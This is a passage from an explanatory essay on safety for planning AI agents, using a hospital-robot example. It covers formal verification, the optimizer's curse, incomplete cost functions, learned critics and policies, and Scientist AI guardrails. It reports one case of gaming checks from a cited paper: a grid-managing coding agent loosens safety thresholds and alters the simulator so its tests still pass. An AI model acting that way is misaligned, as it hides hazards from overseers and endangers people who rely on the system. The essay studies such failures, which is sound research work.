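| 1 | People judge by intuition | Staff read transcripts and object |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model applies the sentence |
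| 3 | Hand-written, for a limited property | "Never contradict the pharmacy log" |
| 4 | Written logic with learned parts for human concepts | A formula that calls a false-belief detector |
| 5 | AI-written parts that people audit | A definition assembled from checked pieces |
| 6 | Hand-written and comprehensive | A full formal definition of deceiving |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The rule with all its proper exceptions |

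A proof at Level 4 would show that the robot never makes a statement that sets off the detector, but not that the detector recognises deception. At Level 6, somebody would have to finish the definition that our engineer couldn't complete earlier. The paper's example of a household robot leaves this work undone, since its specification requires "no harm" to humans without defining harm.

The world model must also include the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. But a patient could misunderstand almost any sentence. If the set includes every possible reaction, the verifier can't certify any statement as not misleading. If it leaves some out, the guarantee doesn't cover patients who react in those ways.

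The guarantee also weakens as the plan gets longer. If the world model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of meeting it in reality. With ε at 0.1 per cent and 500 steps, that minimum is about 61 per cent. LeCun uses the same expression to argue that language models are unreliable.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers worked directly on identifying threats. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Dalrymple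 and colleagues had partly anticipated this, arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair defence of the method against its rivals, but it doesn't make the guarantee any stronger.

The largest test of these ideas has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme first directed by David Dalrymple. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, reports in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. The programme was also meant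 to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified gatekeepers, but Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement is less likely.

The new plan puts cybersecurity first, and a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Cybersecurity suits the method. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Engineers can define what that software must do far more precisely than they can define deceiving a patient. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to check those most carefully.

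### Who sets the terms

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Ammann's thesis turns this into research questions about how groups with different stakes can deliberate about risks and specifications, and how formal bargaining methods might combine their preferences when information about them is incomplete. Success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". ARIA has funded six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications can fit with social values and effective governance.

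Leventov thought that disagreement about ethics and the other disciplines was perhaps the biggest problem for his trained critics. Bargaining may settle such a disagreement for a hospital as a whole, but any deception would affect individual patients. If four patients in five would accept a soothing half-truth about late insulin and the fifth would not, a specification that reflected the majority's considered view would let the robot mislead the fifth too, unless the specification also gave each patient a say in what the robot may tell her.

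## What does a strong planner do to an imperfect cost or world model?

Even if a hospital agrees on what its robot should avoid, the robot's cost function, its world model and any critic it uses will contain mistakes. A person checking one plan at a time might never come across them. A planner compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost, and a plan can get a low estimate because it is good or because the estimate is wrong. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to choose a plan because of an error.

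### The best-looking of a thousand plans

Suppose every route to the ward has a true cost of 7. The robot's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation, σ, of 1. The planner picks the lowest estimate, which is usually an underestimate. The average size of the underestimate depends on how many routes it compares:

| Routes compared | Average underestimate for the chosen route | Average estimated cost | True cost |
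|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 6.15 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 5.46 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 4.49 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.76 | 7 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated the figure for three options. They wrote about people who choose the option with the highest estimated value, but *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions that minimise an estimated cost.

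In this example the curse causes only disappointment, because all the routes are equally good. When some plans are better than others, it can also lead the robot to choose a worse one. Suppose the robot also has a familiar route whose cost it knows to be exactly 5. It will wrongly choose an unfamiliar route if the estimate for any of them falls below 5, and each estimate has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being that far off. This happens 21 per cent of the time with 10 unfamiliar routes, 90 per cent with 100, and almost always with 1,000, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate.

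The problem is smaller when the plans' true costs are far apart, because a much better plan will usually still look best despite estimation errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper that the expected disappointment falls as the gap between the options grows.

They propose adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose unfamiliar routes cost 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The best guess is then halfway between 7 and the estimate, so an estimate of 4.5 becomes 5.75, and the robot stays on the familiar route. But designers have to know roughly how large the errors are. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and the robot starts with the same expectations for every route, the adjustment makes its expectations more realistic without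 changing which route it chooses.

### Shared errors and rare large ones

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm planner described earlier, scores 8,000 candidate movements before it makes one. If the errors in these scores were independent, the cost of the best-looking movement would be underestimated by about 3.8σ. But similar movements tend to have similar errors, which makes the underestimate smaller. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the underestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, the underestimate for the best of 100 plans falls from 2.5σ to 1.25σ.

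An error that makes every plan look safer by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but it can let unsafe plans pass a guardrail with a fixed threshold. If the error makes only some plans look safer, the planner will favour those. For example, a world model that underestimates how far the robot skids on wet floors makes every wet route look too good, and evaluating more wet routes with the same model won't reveal the mistake.

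Heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are rare but not negligible, are more dangerous than normal errors. With normal errors, going from 100 plans to 1,000 adds only about 0.7σ to the underestimate. Suppose instead that the cost estimates are exact for 999 plans in 1,000, but the estimate for the remaining plan is 20 points too low because the world model fails to predict a collision. An engineer who checked 100 random plans would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors. A planner that compared 1,000 plans would have a 63 per cent chance of including a mis-scored one, and with 10,000 it would almost certainly include one. It would then choose a mis-scored plan unless the plans' true costs differed a great deal.

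### A cost that leaves something out

So far the cost has been right on average, but it may instead omit something people care about. Suppose the hospital divides ten hours of corridor time each night between robot deliveries (d hours) and quiet for patients to sleep (q hours). Both have diminishing returns, and the night's value to the hospital is √d + √q. The robot's cost function counts only deliveries.

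| Hours of deliveries | Hours of quiet | Value of the night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (at the start) | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the robot helps, because the hospital had too few deliveries. But its cost function is lowest at ten hours of deliveries, so the robot keeps adding more until nobody can sleep.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that this kind of outcome must occur under certain conditions. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps increasing its score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

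The theorem needs two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value is compact). At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. For any level of value, however low, the robot will then eventually leave people at or below it. This holds for every incomplete objective that rewards more of what it mentions, whatever search method the robot uses. In the hospital, the loss of quiet is limited because quiet cannot fall below zero hours, but a patient's health can fall much further.

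The theorem assumes that the omitted attribute competes with the ones in the objective and that the robot never stops optimising. A robot that finished all its deliveries in two hours and had no reason to do more would leave the patients in peace, so we can't conclude that every incomplete cost function leads to disaster. But both conditions are plausible for a capable agent with an open-ended task, and diminishing returns like those in the example are often enough to meet the first condition.

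One of the three remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to hold constant every attribute the cost omits. With quiet fixed at eight hours, the robot does no harm, but the hospital gets no extra deliveries and the value stays at 4.24. The robot would also have to know which attributes to hold constant, and designers who had a full list could have included those attributes in the cost.

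People could also update the objective at regular intervals. If the robot might do as much harm as possible between updates, the best they can do is switch it off at once, for a gain of zero. They can do better if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. They can then base the objective on the attributes that matter most at the moment, and each step is an improvement. The hospital would ask for more deliveries until there were five hours of them, and then stop.

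Their last remedy combines regular updates to the objective with holding constant the attributes it omits. Under some further assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. But it requires people to keep revising the objective, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable, and it works only if the robot doesn't interfere with the revisions.

### How much would a safe cost have to specify?

Designers may be unable to avoid omissions just by putting more into the cost. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that an objective that scores only outcomes may need a prohibitive amount of information to be safe, whether engineers write it in code or a network learns it. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and tries to reduce the number of outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the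 safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. The difficulty is to rule out every such trick in advance. The main theorem gives a minimum for the information the objective must contain about what people want:

bits ≥ D / p

D measures, in bits, how much better the outcome has to be than the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The probability p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is small, the designers need many safe alternatives in case their preferred outcomes are unattainable.

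If rewards run up to 1, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, then D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, multiplied by millions or billions of alternatives. The minimum could therefore be trivial or prohibitive, depending on quantities nobody has measured.

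The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so if the robot learned that it is bad to hit a patient in the east corridor, it would learn nothing about hitting one in the west corridor. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount of information required to remain very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

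### A plan that works only in imagination

A complete cost function is not enough if the world model is wrong. The robot may find a plan that scores well because the model wrongly predicts, for example, that the robot can pass through a closing fire door. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, measured this effect in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). They compared a plan's final distance from the goal as predicted by the world model with its final distance in a simulator.

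In a maze task, a planner that used gradients steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the real distance. A planner that sampled plans with the cross-entropy method had practically no gap between the two, even though it scored 9,000 action sequences each time it planned. So the gap doesn't depend only on how many plans are scored. The researchers suspect that gradients lead the planner smoothly into situations unlike the training data, and that the predicted cost has many false low points where the planner can get stuck.

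They tried two ways of retraining the world model. In *online world modeling*, they ran the gradient planner's chosen actions in the simulator and trained the model on what actually happened. In *adversarial world modeling*, they slightly changed recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the original outcome. The table gives success rates over 50 trials.

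| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, trained on planner's mistakes | Gradients, adversarial training | Sampling, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Two rooms | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Two-joint arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own mistakes helped in only one of three tasks. It also needs a simulator, and without one a hospital would have to let the robot make those mistakes in the real world. Adversarial training helped in all three tasks and in three others, including one with a rope and one with loose particles. Agrawal and colleagues found that it smoothed the predicted cost and narrowed the gap between prediction and reality.

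Adversarial training roughly doubles the most compute-intensive part of training, and adversarial changes that are too large make the model worse. Planning by sampling avoids the retraining but takes more than ten times as long. The team ran only fifty trials per task and hasn't shown that the improved planner runs reliably on a physical robot.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as dangerous

A robot can also avoid plans whose outcomes its world model can't predict well. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows why this is needed, using a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of driving into one of two forbidden areas. The model wrongly predicted that a car entering that area would jump to a safe place, so a safety filter would have approved the manoeuvre.

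They extended the latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues had tested on the bag of Skittles. The new version adds several small networks, each trained to predict the next state and how much random noise to expect. If the networks disagree by more than the noise explains, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The safety score becomes

safety = min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ is the old score from the failure classifier, u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The score falls below zero if the classifier predicts a failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The filter then looks ahead as before, so it steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

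The team held back 100 recordings to set the threshold, ε, for a simulated block task. They chose ε so that at least 95 per cent of the steps should stay below it in at least 95 per cent of familiar runs. In one test with the car, the filter detected 95 per cent of unsafe states, but only 43 per cent after the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

In the block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each method from 1,000 starting positions.

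| Method | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty-aware filter cut failures by a third compared with the earlier filter, but it overrode about five times as many actions and left more runs unfinished. When the team didn't separate noise from ignorance (last row), failures fell slightly further, but more than a quarter of the runs never finished.

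Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on the game Jenga, where players pull blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down. It fell in 82 per cent of replays with the earlier filter and 8 per cent with the new one. This is impressive, though the replays don't show how often the arm could still have pulled out its block.

The statistical guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar situation, or that predictions in familiar ones are correct. The networks learn from the same recordings, so they can agree on a wrong prediction. The filter also doesn't fix an incomplete cost function. All the networks might correctly predict that the robot will run through the ward all night, and the cost function would still not count the lost sleep.

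### Searching less hard

If strong optimisation makes errors dangerous, designers can weaken it. Their robot might stop searching early or stay close to a default behaviour. Marklund and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent chooses plans at random, with better-scoring plans more likely. A number λ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent ignores the scores and follows the default. As λ grows, the agent comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring plan.

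Suppose the default is to choose at random from 1,000 plans. Of these, 499 are useless, with a score and a true value of 0, and 500 are good, with a score and a true value of 2. The last one exploits a loophole, with a score of 10 but a true value of −10. Each plan's probability is proportional to e^(λ × score).

| λ | Chance of a good plan | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
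| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.9% | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 7.4% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 14% | 84% | −8.12 |

A little optimisation pressure helps, but a lot is disastrous, a pattern that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They prove that, under mild conditions, some objective with very little information about people's wishes can beat the default if the pressure is low enough. But designers can't use the theorem to work out how much pressure to apply. They could find the best setting in the example only if they knew about the loophole, and then they could remove it instead. Weak optimisation also limits what the agent can achieve. The best average in the table is 1.14, although half the plans are worth 2.

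### Planning for the worst

Worst-case planning could also guard against errors in the world model if the planner ran each plan through several models and judged it by the worst result. But then a single wrong model can make the planner reject a good plan. If four models correctly predict that the service lift is quicker and safe, and a fifth wrongly predicts an accident there, the robot will take the slower corridor on every trip.

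Pessimism also has to target the right things. Seo and colleagues adapted two reinforcement learning methods, CQL and COMBO, that train a system to give low values to actions missing from its data. In the block task, CQL failed in 33 per cent of runs, slightly more than the earlier safety filter. COMBO overrode 55 per cent of actions and still failed in 41 per cent of runs, as often as the robot with no filter.

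Designers could also apply the worst-case rule to several candidate cost functions. If one of them counted patients' sleep, a night of uninterrupted deliveries would get a bad score. But the robot would do less whenever the candidates disagreed, and the rule would not protect against an omission they all shared.

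## How do learned critics and amortized policies bring learned values back?

A hand-written cost can score only the states that a planner predicts, and planners cannot predict far ahead. LeCun therefore gives his agent a critic, which estimates future costs, and a policy, which replaces planning in familiar situations. Both learn from data, so an agent whose intrinsic cost is entirely hand-written can still base many of its actions on learned judgments of what is good or bad.

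### Beyond the planner's horizon

Suppose the hospital robot looks H steps ahead. It adds up the intrinsic costs of the H states it predicts, then adds the critic's estimate for the last one:

score = IC(s[1]) + IC(s[2]) + … + IC(s[H]) + TC(s[H])

(LeCun's 2022 equations add the critic's estimate at every step. Reinforcement learning systems that plan usually add it only at the end, so that they don't count the same future cost several times.)

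Let H be 10. The robot can take the east corridor, which costs 2 over the first ten steps, or the service lift, which costs 4. In the corridor it will have to squeeze past a patient at step 30, which breaches a guardrail and adds a cost of 5, the only cost on either route after step 10. The critic correctly predicts a cost of 0 after step 10 for the lift, but only 1 for the corridor.

| Route | Steps 1 to 10 | Critic's estimate | Planner's score | True cost |
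|---|---|---|---|---|
| East corridor | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Service lift | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The robot takes the corridor even though the guardrail has the right formula and weight, and the world model may have predicted all ten steps perfectly. The decision would have changed only if the critic had predicted more than 2. A hard constraint on the predicted states wouldn't have helped, because it can only rule out breaches within those ten steps.

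Replanning gives the robot another chance to avoid the breach. At step 20 the breach is ten steps away, so it appears in the planner's own predictions. The robot loses only some time if it can turn round, but the breach may be unavoidable if the corridor is too narrow or porters have lined up beds behind it. The critic therefore matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse. Many decisions in conversation are hard to reverse, since a robot can't take back a false reassurance after a patient has acted on it.

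Prediction errors build up when an agent plans further ahead. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) adds that long predictions can become unstable or require a lot of compute, and describes two responses. One is hierarchical planning, which LeCun also proposes. The other is to add a signal of how valuable each predicted future is, usually from a critic.

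### What the critic learns

To train the critic, LeCun's agent stores each state in memory with its time and its intrinsic cost. The critic later retrieves a state from time τ and the intrinsic cost from a later time, τ + δ. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

‖IC(s[τ + δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

The critic's target comes from the fixed cost, but what the critic learns also depends on the form of the rule, the choice of δ, and the experiences in the memory. So the critic doesn't only extend the designers' values further into the future.

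Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average. Suppose five corridors look alike to the critic at step 10, and only one leads to a breach worth 5. The best prediction for all five is then 1, the estimate in our example. If the robot can't tell the corridors apart, taking the corridor is the right choice on average, because its expected cost is 3. But if the robot's cameras show a difference that the critic hasn't learned to use, the robot will cause a breach it could have avoided.

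The choice of δ determines which later costs count. If δ is 10, the critic at step 10 learns to predict the cost at step 20, and the breach at step 30 has no effect on its estimate. LeCun calls this rule a simple scenario and says a critic could instead predict *discounted* future costs, which shrink by a fixed factor with each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a breach with a cost of 5 that comes 20 steps later counts as 5 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.8. A perfect critic of this kind would give the corridor a total of 3.8, and the robot would still take it. The discount factor therefore determines whether the patient's safety outweighs the delay in this example.

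The costs that follow a state also depend on what the robot did next. Suppose engineers fill the memory during trials in which a skilled attendant takes over whenever a corridor gets crowded. The critic will learn that crowded corridors lead to few breaches, which may not be true when the attendant is absent. The memory can also include states that the robot only predicted while planning, in which case errors in the world model carry over to the critic.

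LeCun expects the agent to keep training or adapting the critic as it gains experience. He makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent drift, but the critic can still drift, and it affects the same decisions. Engineers can check the critic by comparing its past predictions with the intrinsic costs that followed. This check is weakest for rare events. If the robot breaches a guardrail on one trip in 10,000, a critic that always predicts zero will look almost perfect.

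### Experts and the configurator

The critic can also learn from people. When LeCun's agent infers an objective by watching experts, that objective becomes a term in the critic, and the agent minimises it together with the hand-written terms.

In the earlier example, with a weight of 5 on near passes, the short route past the patient cost 9 and the clear route cost 7, so the robot took the clear one. Suppose the robot has also watched nurses, who never use the clear route because it is a long walk, and has learned a term that adds 3 to the cost of any route nurses avoid. The clear route now costs 10, so the robot goes past the patient. The guardrail still has a weight of 5, but the learned term reverses the choice. The nurses may have had a good reason to pass the patient, such as being able to stop and steady them, but the robot may not be able to do that.

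LeCun also allows a more direct form of imitation, in which the agent trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions. This method doesn't use a cost function, so if the nurses soothe patients with half-truths, the policy may learn to do so too.

Learned values can also enter through the configurator, which sets the weights on all the cost terms, both fixed and trainable, and chooses what the trainable terms are for. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, the slides for an April 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) has the configurator set subgoals and the trainable cost implement them. With an anxious patient, the subgoal might be "calm her down" or "tell her where her insulin is", and only the second gives the robot a reason to be honest.

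LeCun hasn't settled how the configurator would learn to do this. Suppose engineers trained it to complete as many deliveries as possible. In the two-route example, a weight of 5 on near passes leads to a 70-second trip, and a weight of 2 leads to a 40-second trip. Training would therefore favour the lower weight. The number of deliveries would become the agent's real objective, and the guardrail weight would be adjusted to increase it. To prevent this, the engineers could fix the guardrail weights, or train the configurator on an objective that includes the guardrails at full weight.

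Fixing the weights would not be quite enough, because the configurator also adjusts the perception module to extract what the task requires. If the configurator learned that door numbers matter for deliveries and crutches don't, the state might no longer include the crutches, and a guardrail about patients on crutches would have nothing to score.

### Compiling plans into a policy

Planning takes a lot of computation. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each movement of its robot arm. LeCun's agent also has only one world model, which it must set up for the task at hand, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. His solution is to "compile" plans into a policy. The agent plans as usual and finds the best sequence of actions, ǎ[0] to ǎ[T]. Training then adjusts the policy, A, to reduce

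D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where D is a measure of the difference between the planned action and the policy's action in the same state. The agent can have several policies, each for a different set of tasks, and run them at the same time.

The agent can use a trained policy in two ways. The policy can propose a first draft of a plan, which the agent then improves by planning, so the cost function still scores the result. Or the policy can act directly, in Mode-1, without using the cost. In LeCun's account, the cost module still computes the cost of the current state and stores it in memory. So if the policy steered the robot too close to a patient, the robot would record the near pass but do nothing to prevent it. In Mode-1, the guardrail affects the robot's actions only through the plans that the policy learned to copy.

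Even a policy that copies the planner very accurately makes some mistakes. If it agrees with the planner on 99.9 per cent of decisions and its errors are independent, the chance that it departs from the planner at least once in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A robot that makes one decision per second reaches 1,000 in under 17 minutes. With 99.99 per cent agreement, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, but a robot that works all day would still depart from the planner several times.

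Most departures would be harmless, such as taking a corner slightly wide. However, real errors are unlikely to be independent. The policy might make none on a quiet afternoon and dozens during an evacuation. One error can also lead to others by putting the robot in a position that the planner would have avoided and that therefore hardly appears in the policy's training data.

The training rule doesn't distinguish between harmless and dangerous errors unless the designers build the difference into D. Otherwise, drifting 30 centimetres to the right counts as the same error in an empty hall as beside a patient. Some choices of D can also make the policy do something the planner never did. Suppose a patient stands in the middle of a corridor, and the planner steers round her on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If D is the squared difference in steering angle, the single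 angle that minimizes the expected error is the average, which steers straight at her.

A policy can also match the planner throughout training for the wrong reason. Suppose the planner slows down near people, and everyone in the training corridors wears a hospital gown. A policy that slows down near gowns would make the same decisions in training, but would drive at full speed past a visitor in a coat. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the system is still competent in the new situation but behaves as though it had a different goal. The planner wouldn't make this mistake if its cost used the measured distance to any person, whatever they were wearing.

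### When the critic is far too optimistic

TD-MPC2 is a reinforcement learning system that learns a world model, a critic and a policy, and plans with all three. It predicts rewards a short way ahead and adds the critic's estimate of what follows, as in the corridor example, except that it maximises reward instead of minimising cost. A critic that overestimates value in TD-MPC2 therefore has the same effect as one that underestimates future costs in LeCun's design.

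Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured how accurate this critic was. They compared its estimates with the average reward that the policy earned over 100 simulated runs. The more numbers it took to specify an action, the more the critic tended to overestimate:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Error in the critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot stands up | 4 | 15% |
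| Robot dog trots | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid walks up and down ramps | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid runs | 61 | 2,159% |

The simulator defined the reward in each task, so the errors don't come from a badly written objective. On the harder tasks, the errors also didn't shrink towards zero with more training.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The critic is supposed to estimate how well the policy would do on its own, but the planner chooses the actions that produce the training data. Because the planner is better than the policy, it avoids many of the policy's mistakes. The data therefore doesn't show how those mistakes would turn out, and nothing in it corrects the critic when it overestimates their value.

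They illustrate this with a small world of six states. Two of the states are end points, and the critic overrates one of them. An agent that starts on the left looks one step ahead, finds the better end point and always goes there. It never visits the overrated one, so the critic never corrects its estimate. When the agent later starts on the right, the same estimate leads it to the worse end point. An agent without a planner would have gone to the overrated end point early on and corrected the mistake. For the hospital robot, a good record on familiar routes may be weak evidence that the critic's estimates are accurate elsewhere.

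Planning reduces the damage from a bad critic, but possibly not by much. Lin and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem that limits how far a planner can fall short of the best possible behaviour. Compared with following the critic alone, looking H steps ahead multiplies the effect of the critic's errors on this limit by at most γ^(H−1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and H at 10, the factor is 0.91, a guaranteed reduction of only 9 per cent. Halving the effect would take about 70 steps, and the part of the limit due to world-model errors grows as the planner looks further ahead. These are worst-case figures, and TD-MPC2 performs well on some tasks even though its critic is too optimistic.

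TD-M(PC)² reduces TD-MPC2's overestimation of values by adding a term to the policy's training that rewards it for staying close to actions the planner has taken. The critic then has to judge fewer unfamiliar actions. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation, and it brought the critic's estimates much closer to the true values on all four tasks. On 14 humanoid movement tasks, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score. The new agent also moved more cautiously, whereas TD-MPC2 made exaggerated movements that fitted its inflated estimates.

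On seven other difficult tasks, the new method was only slightly better on average, with clear gains for the robot dog and little change for a simpler humanoid. In a test on two tasks, Lin and colleagues trained the policy to copy the planner's past actions without using the critic, and it did nearly as well. That is encouraging for LeCun's proposal to compile plans into policies, at least for performance. None of these tasks included a guardrail, so we can't tell from the results how often a compiled policy would break one. A safety critic may be harder to train than these critics were, because it has to learn from breaches that a good planner rarely commits.

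### A learned value inside a written formula

Minimising the distance to the goal's representation, as V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel do, can mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. If the goal is just behind a wall, moving towards the wall reduces the distance, but the agent has to move away from the goal to reach the door.

In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, trained the network that produces the representations so that the distance between two states roughly reflects how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. Two points on opposite sides of a wall should then be far apart in the representation, even if they look close together in the picture. The planner still minimises a distance, but that distance is now a learned value function that serves as a critic.

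The tests used a simulated room divided by a wall with a door, and small mazes whose layouts weren't in the training data. In one version, the distance could differ by direction, which suits places that are easier to enter than to leave. The table gives the success rates. Its first row shows the better of two methods trained only on prediction.

| How the representation was trained | Wall, small movements | Wall, larger movements | Maze |
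|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Learned value, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Learned value, distance can differ by direction | 71% | 96% | 63% |

Learned values helped in the room with the wall. The maze results are less clear. The version with ordinary distance did slightly worse than prediction alone, and with only 80 mazes, the nine-point gain in the last row could be chance. Destrade and colleagues conclude from the imperfect results that the learned values are inaccurate, especially for states that are far apart. Training includes few examples of distant pairs, and the signal that would correct the estimates gets weaker as the distance grows. Destrade and colleagues also warn that the method is biased in environments with random events, which would include hospital corridors.

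The critic is therefore likely to be least accurate at long range, where planning depends on it most. The experiment also shows that a written formula may reveal little about an agent's values. An engineer who read the code before and after the change would find much the same distance formula, but the agent would rank plans differently because training had changed which states count as close.

### Quick answers in Scientist AI

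The Predictor in Bengio's design can take a similar shortcut by approximating the posterior in a single pass through its network. This is called *amortization*, because the system does the heavy computation during training and reuses the result for all later answers. LeCun's policy amortizes planning in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe such fast computation as potentially incoherent and "brittle out of distribution".

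A critic or policy learns what to prefer, so its errors can act like a new goal. Errors in the Predictor, which learns what is probable, make its risk estimates wrong but don't give the system anything to pursue. But even a small error in a risk estimate can reverse the guardrail's decision.

Suppose the risk of injury under the exact posterior is 0.1 per cent if the robot waits and 0.4 per cent if it goes. The log-odds rise by 1.39, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 should block the trip. Now suppose the fast Predictor estimates the first risk correctly but the second as 0.15 per cent, an error of a quarter of a percentage point. The log-odds then rise by only 0.41, and the guardrail lets the robot go.

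Bengio and colleagues particularly want to avoid errors where the Predictor is confident and the posterior isn't, such as when the Predictor puts a risk below 5 per cent and the posterior puts it above 10 per cent. They prove that such errors become vanishingly rare with enough training, provided that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, it may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. An evacuation would raise many unusual questions at once. The error in our example is too small to count with limits of 5 and 10 per cent, but it would count with stricter limits, such as 0.175 and 0.35 per cent. The proof also covers these limits, but it doesn't specify how much training they would require.

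They recommend conservative margins, and withholding an answer when the uncertainty is large. In our example, the designers could add 0.25 percentage points to every estimate of the risk of going. This would block the dangerous trip, but it would also block a trip with a true risk of 0.1 per cent, no higher than the risk of waiting, because the guardrail would treat that risk as 0.35 per cent, a rise of 1.26 in log-odds. For rare harms, a margin can separate safe actions from dangerous ones only if the Predictor is accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point.

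The Explainer is also amortized, because it has learned to propose a few relevant hidden facts instead of checking every possible one. If it never proposes that the floor is wet, the slow answer won't explicitly cover that possibility, and its accuracy there will depend on what the fast Predictor has learned about wet floors. The Predictor assigns the probabilities, so the Explainer can't make the floor dry by proposing that it is, but it can still affect the answer by leaving facts out.

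Scientist AI has an advantage over a policy in Mode-1 because the guardrail is meant to check everything before release. Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding program to take proposals from an untrusted agent, as long as the guardrail assesses them. A compiled policy could be that agent, and its mistakes would then matter only if the Predictor failed to detect the danger.

### Repairing the shortcuts

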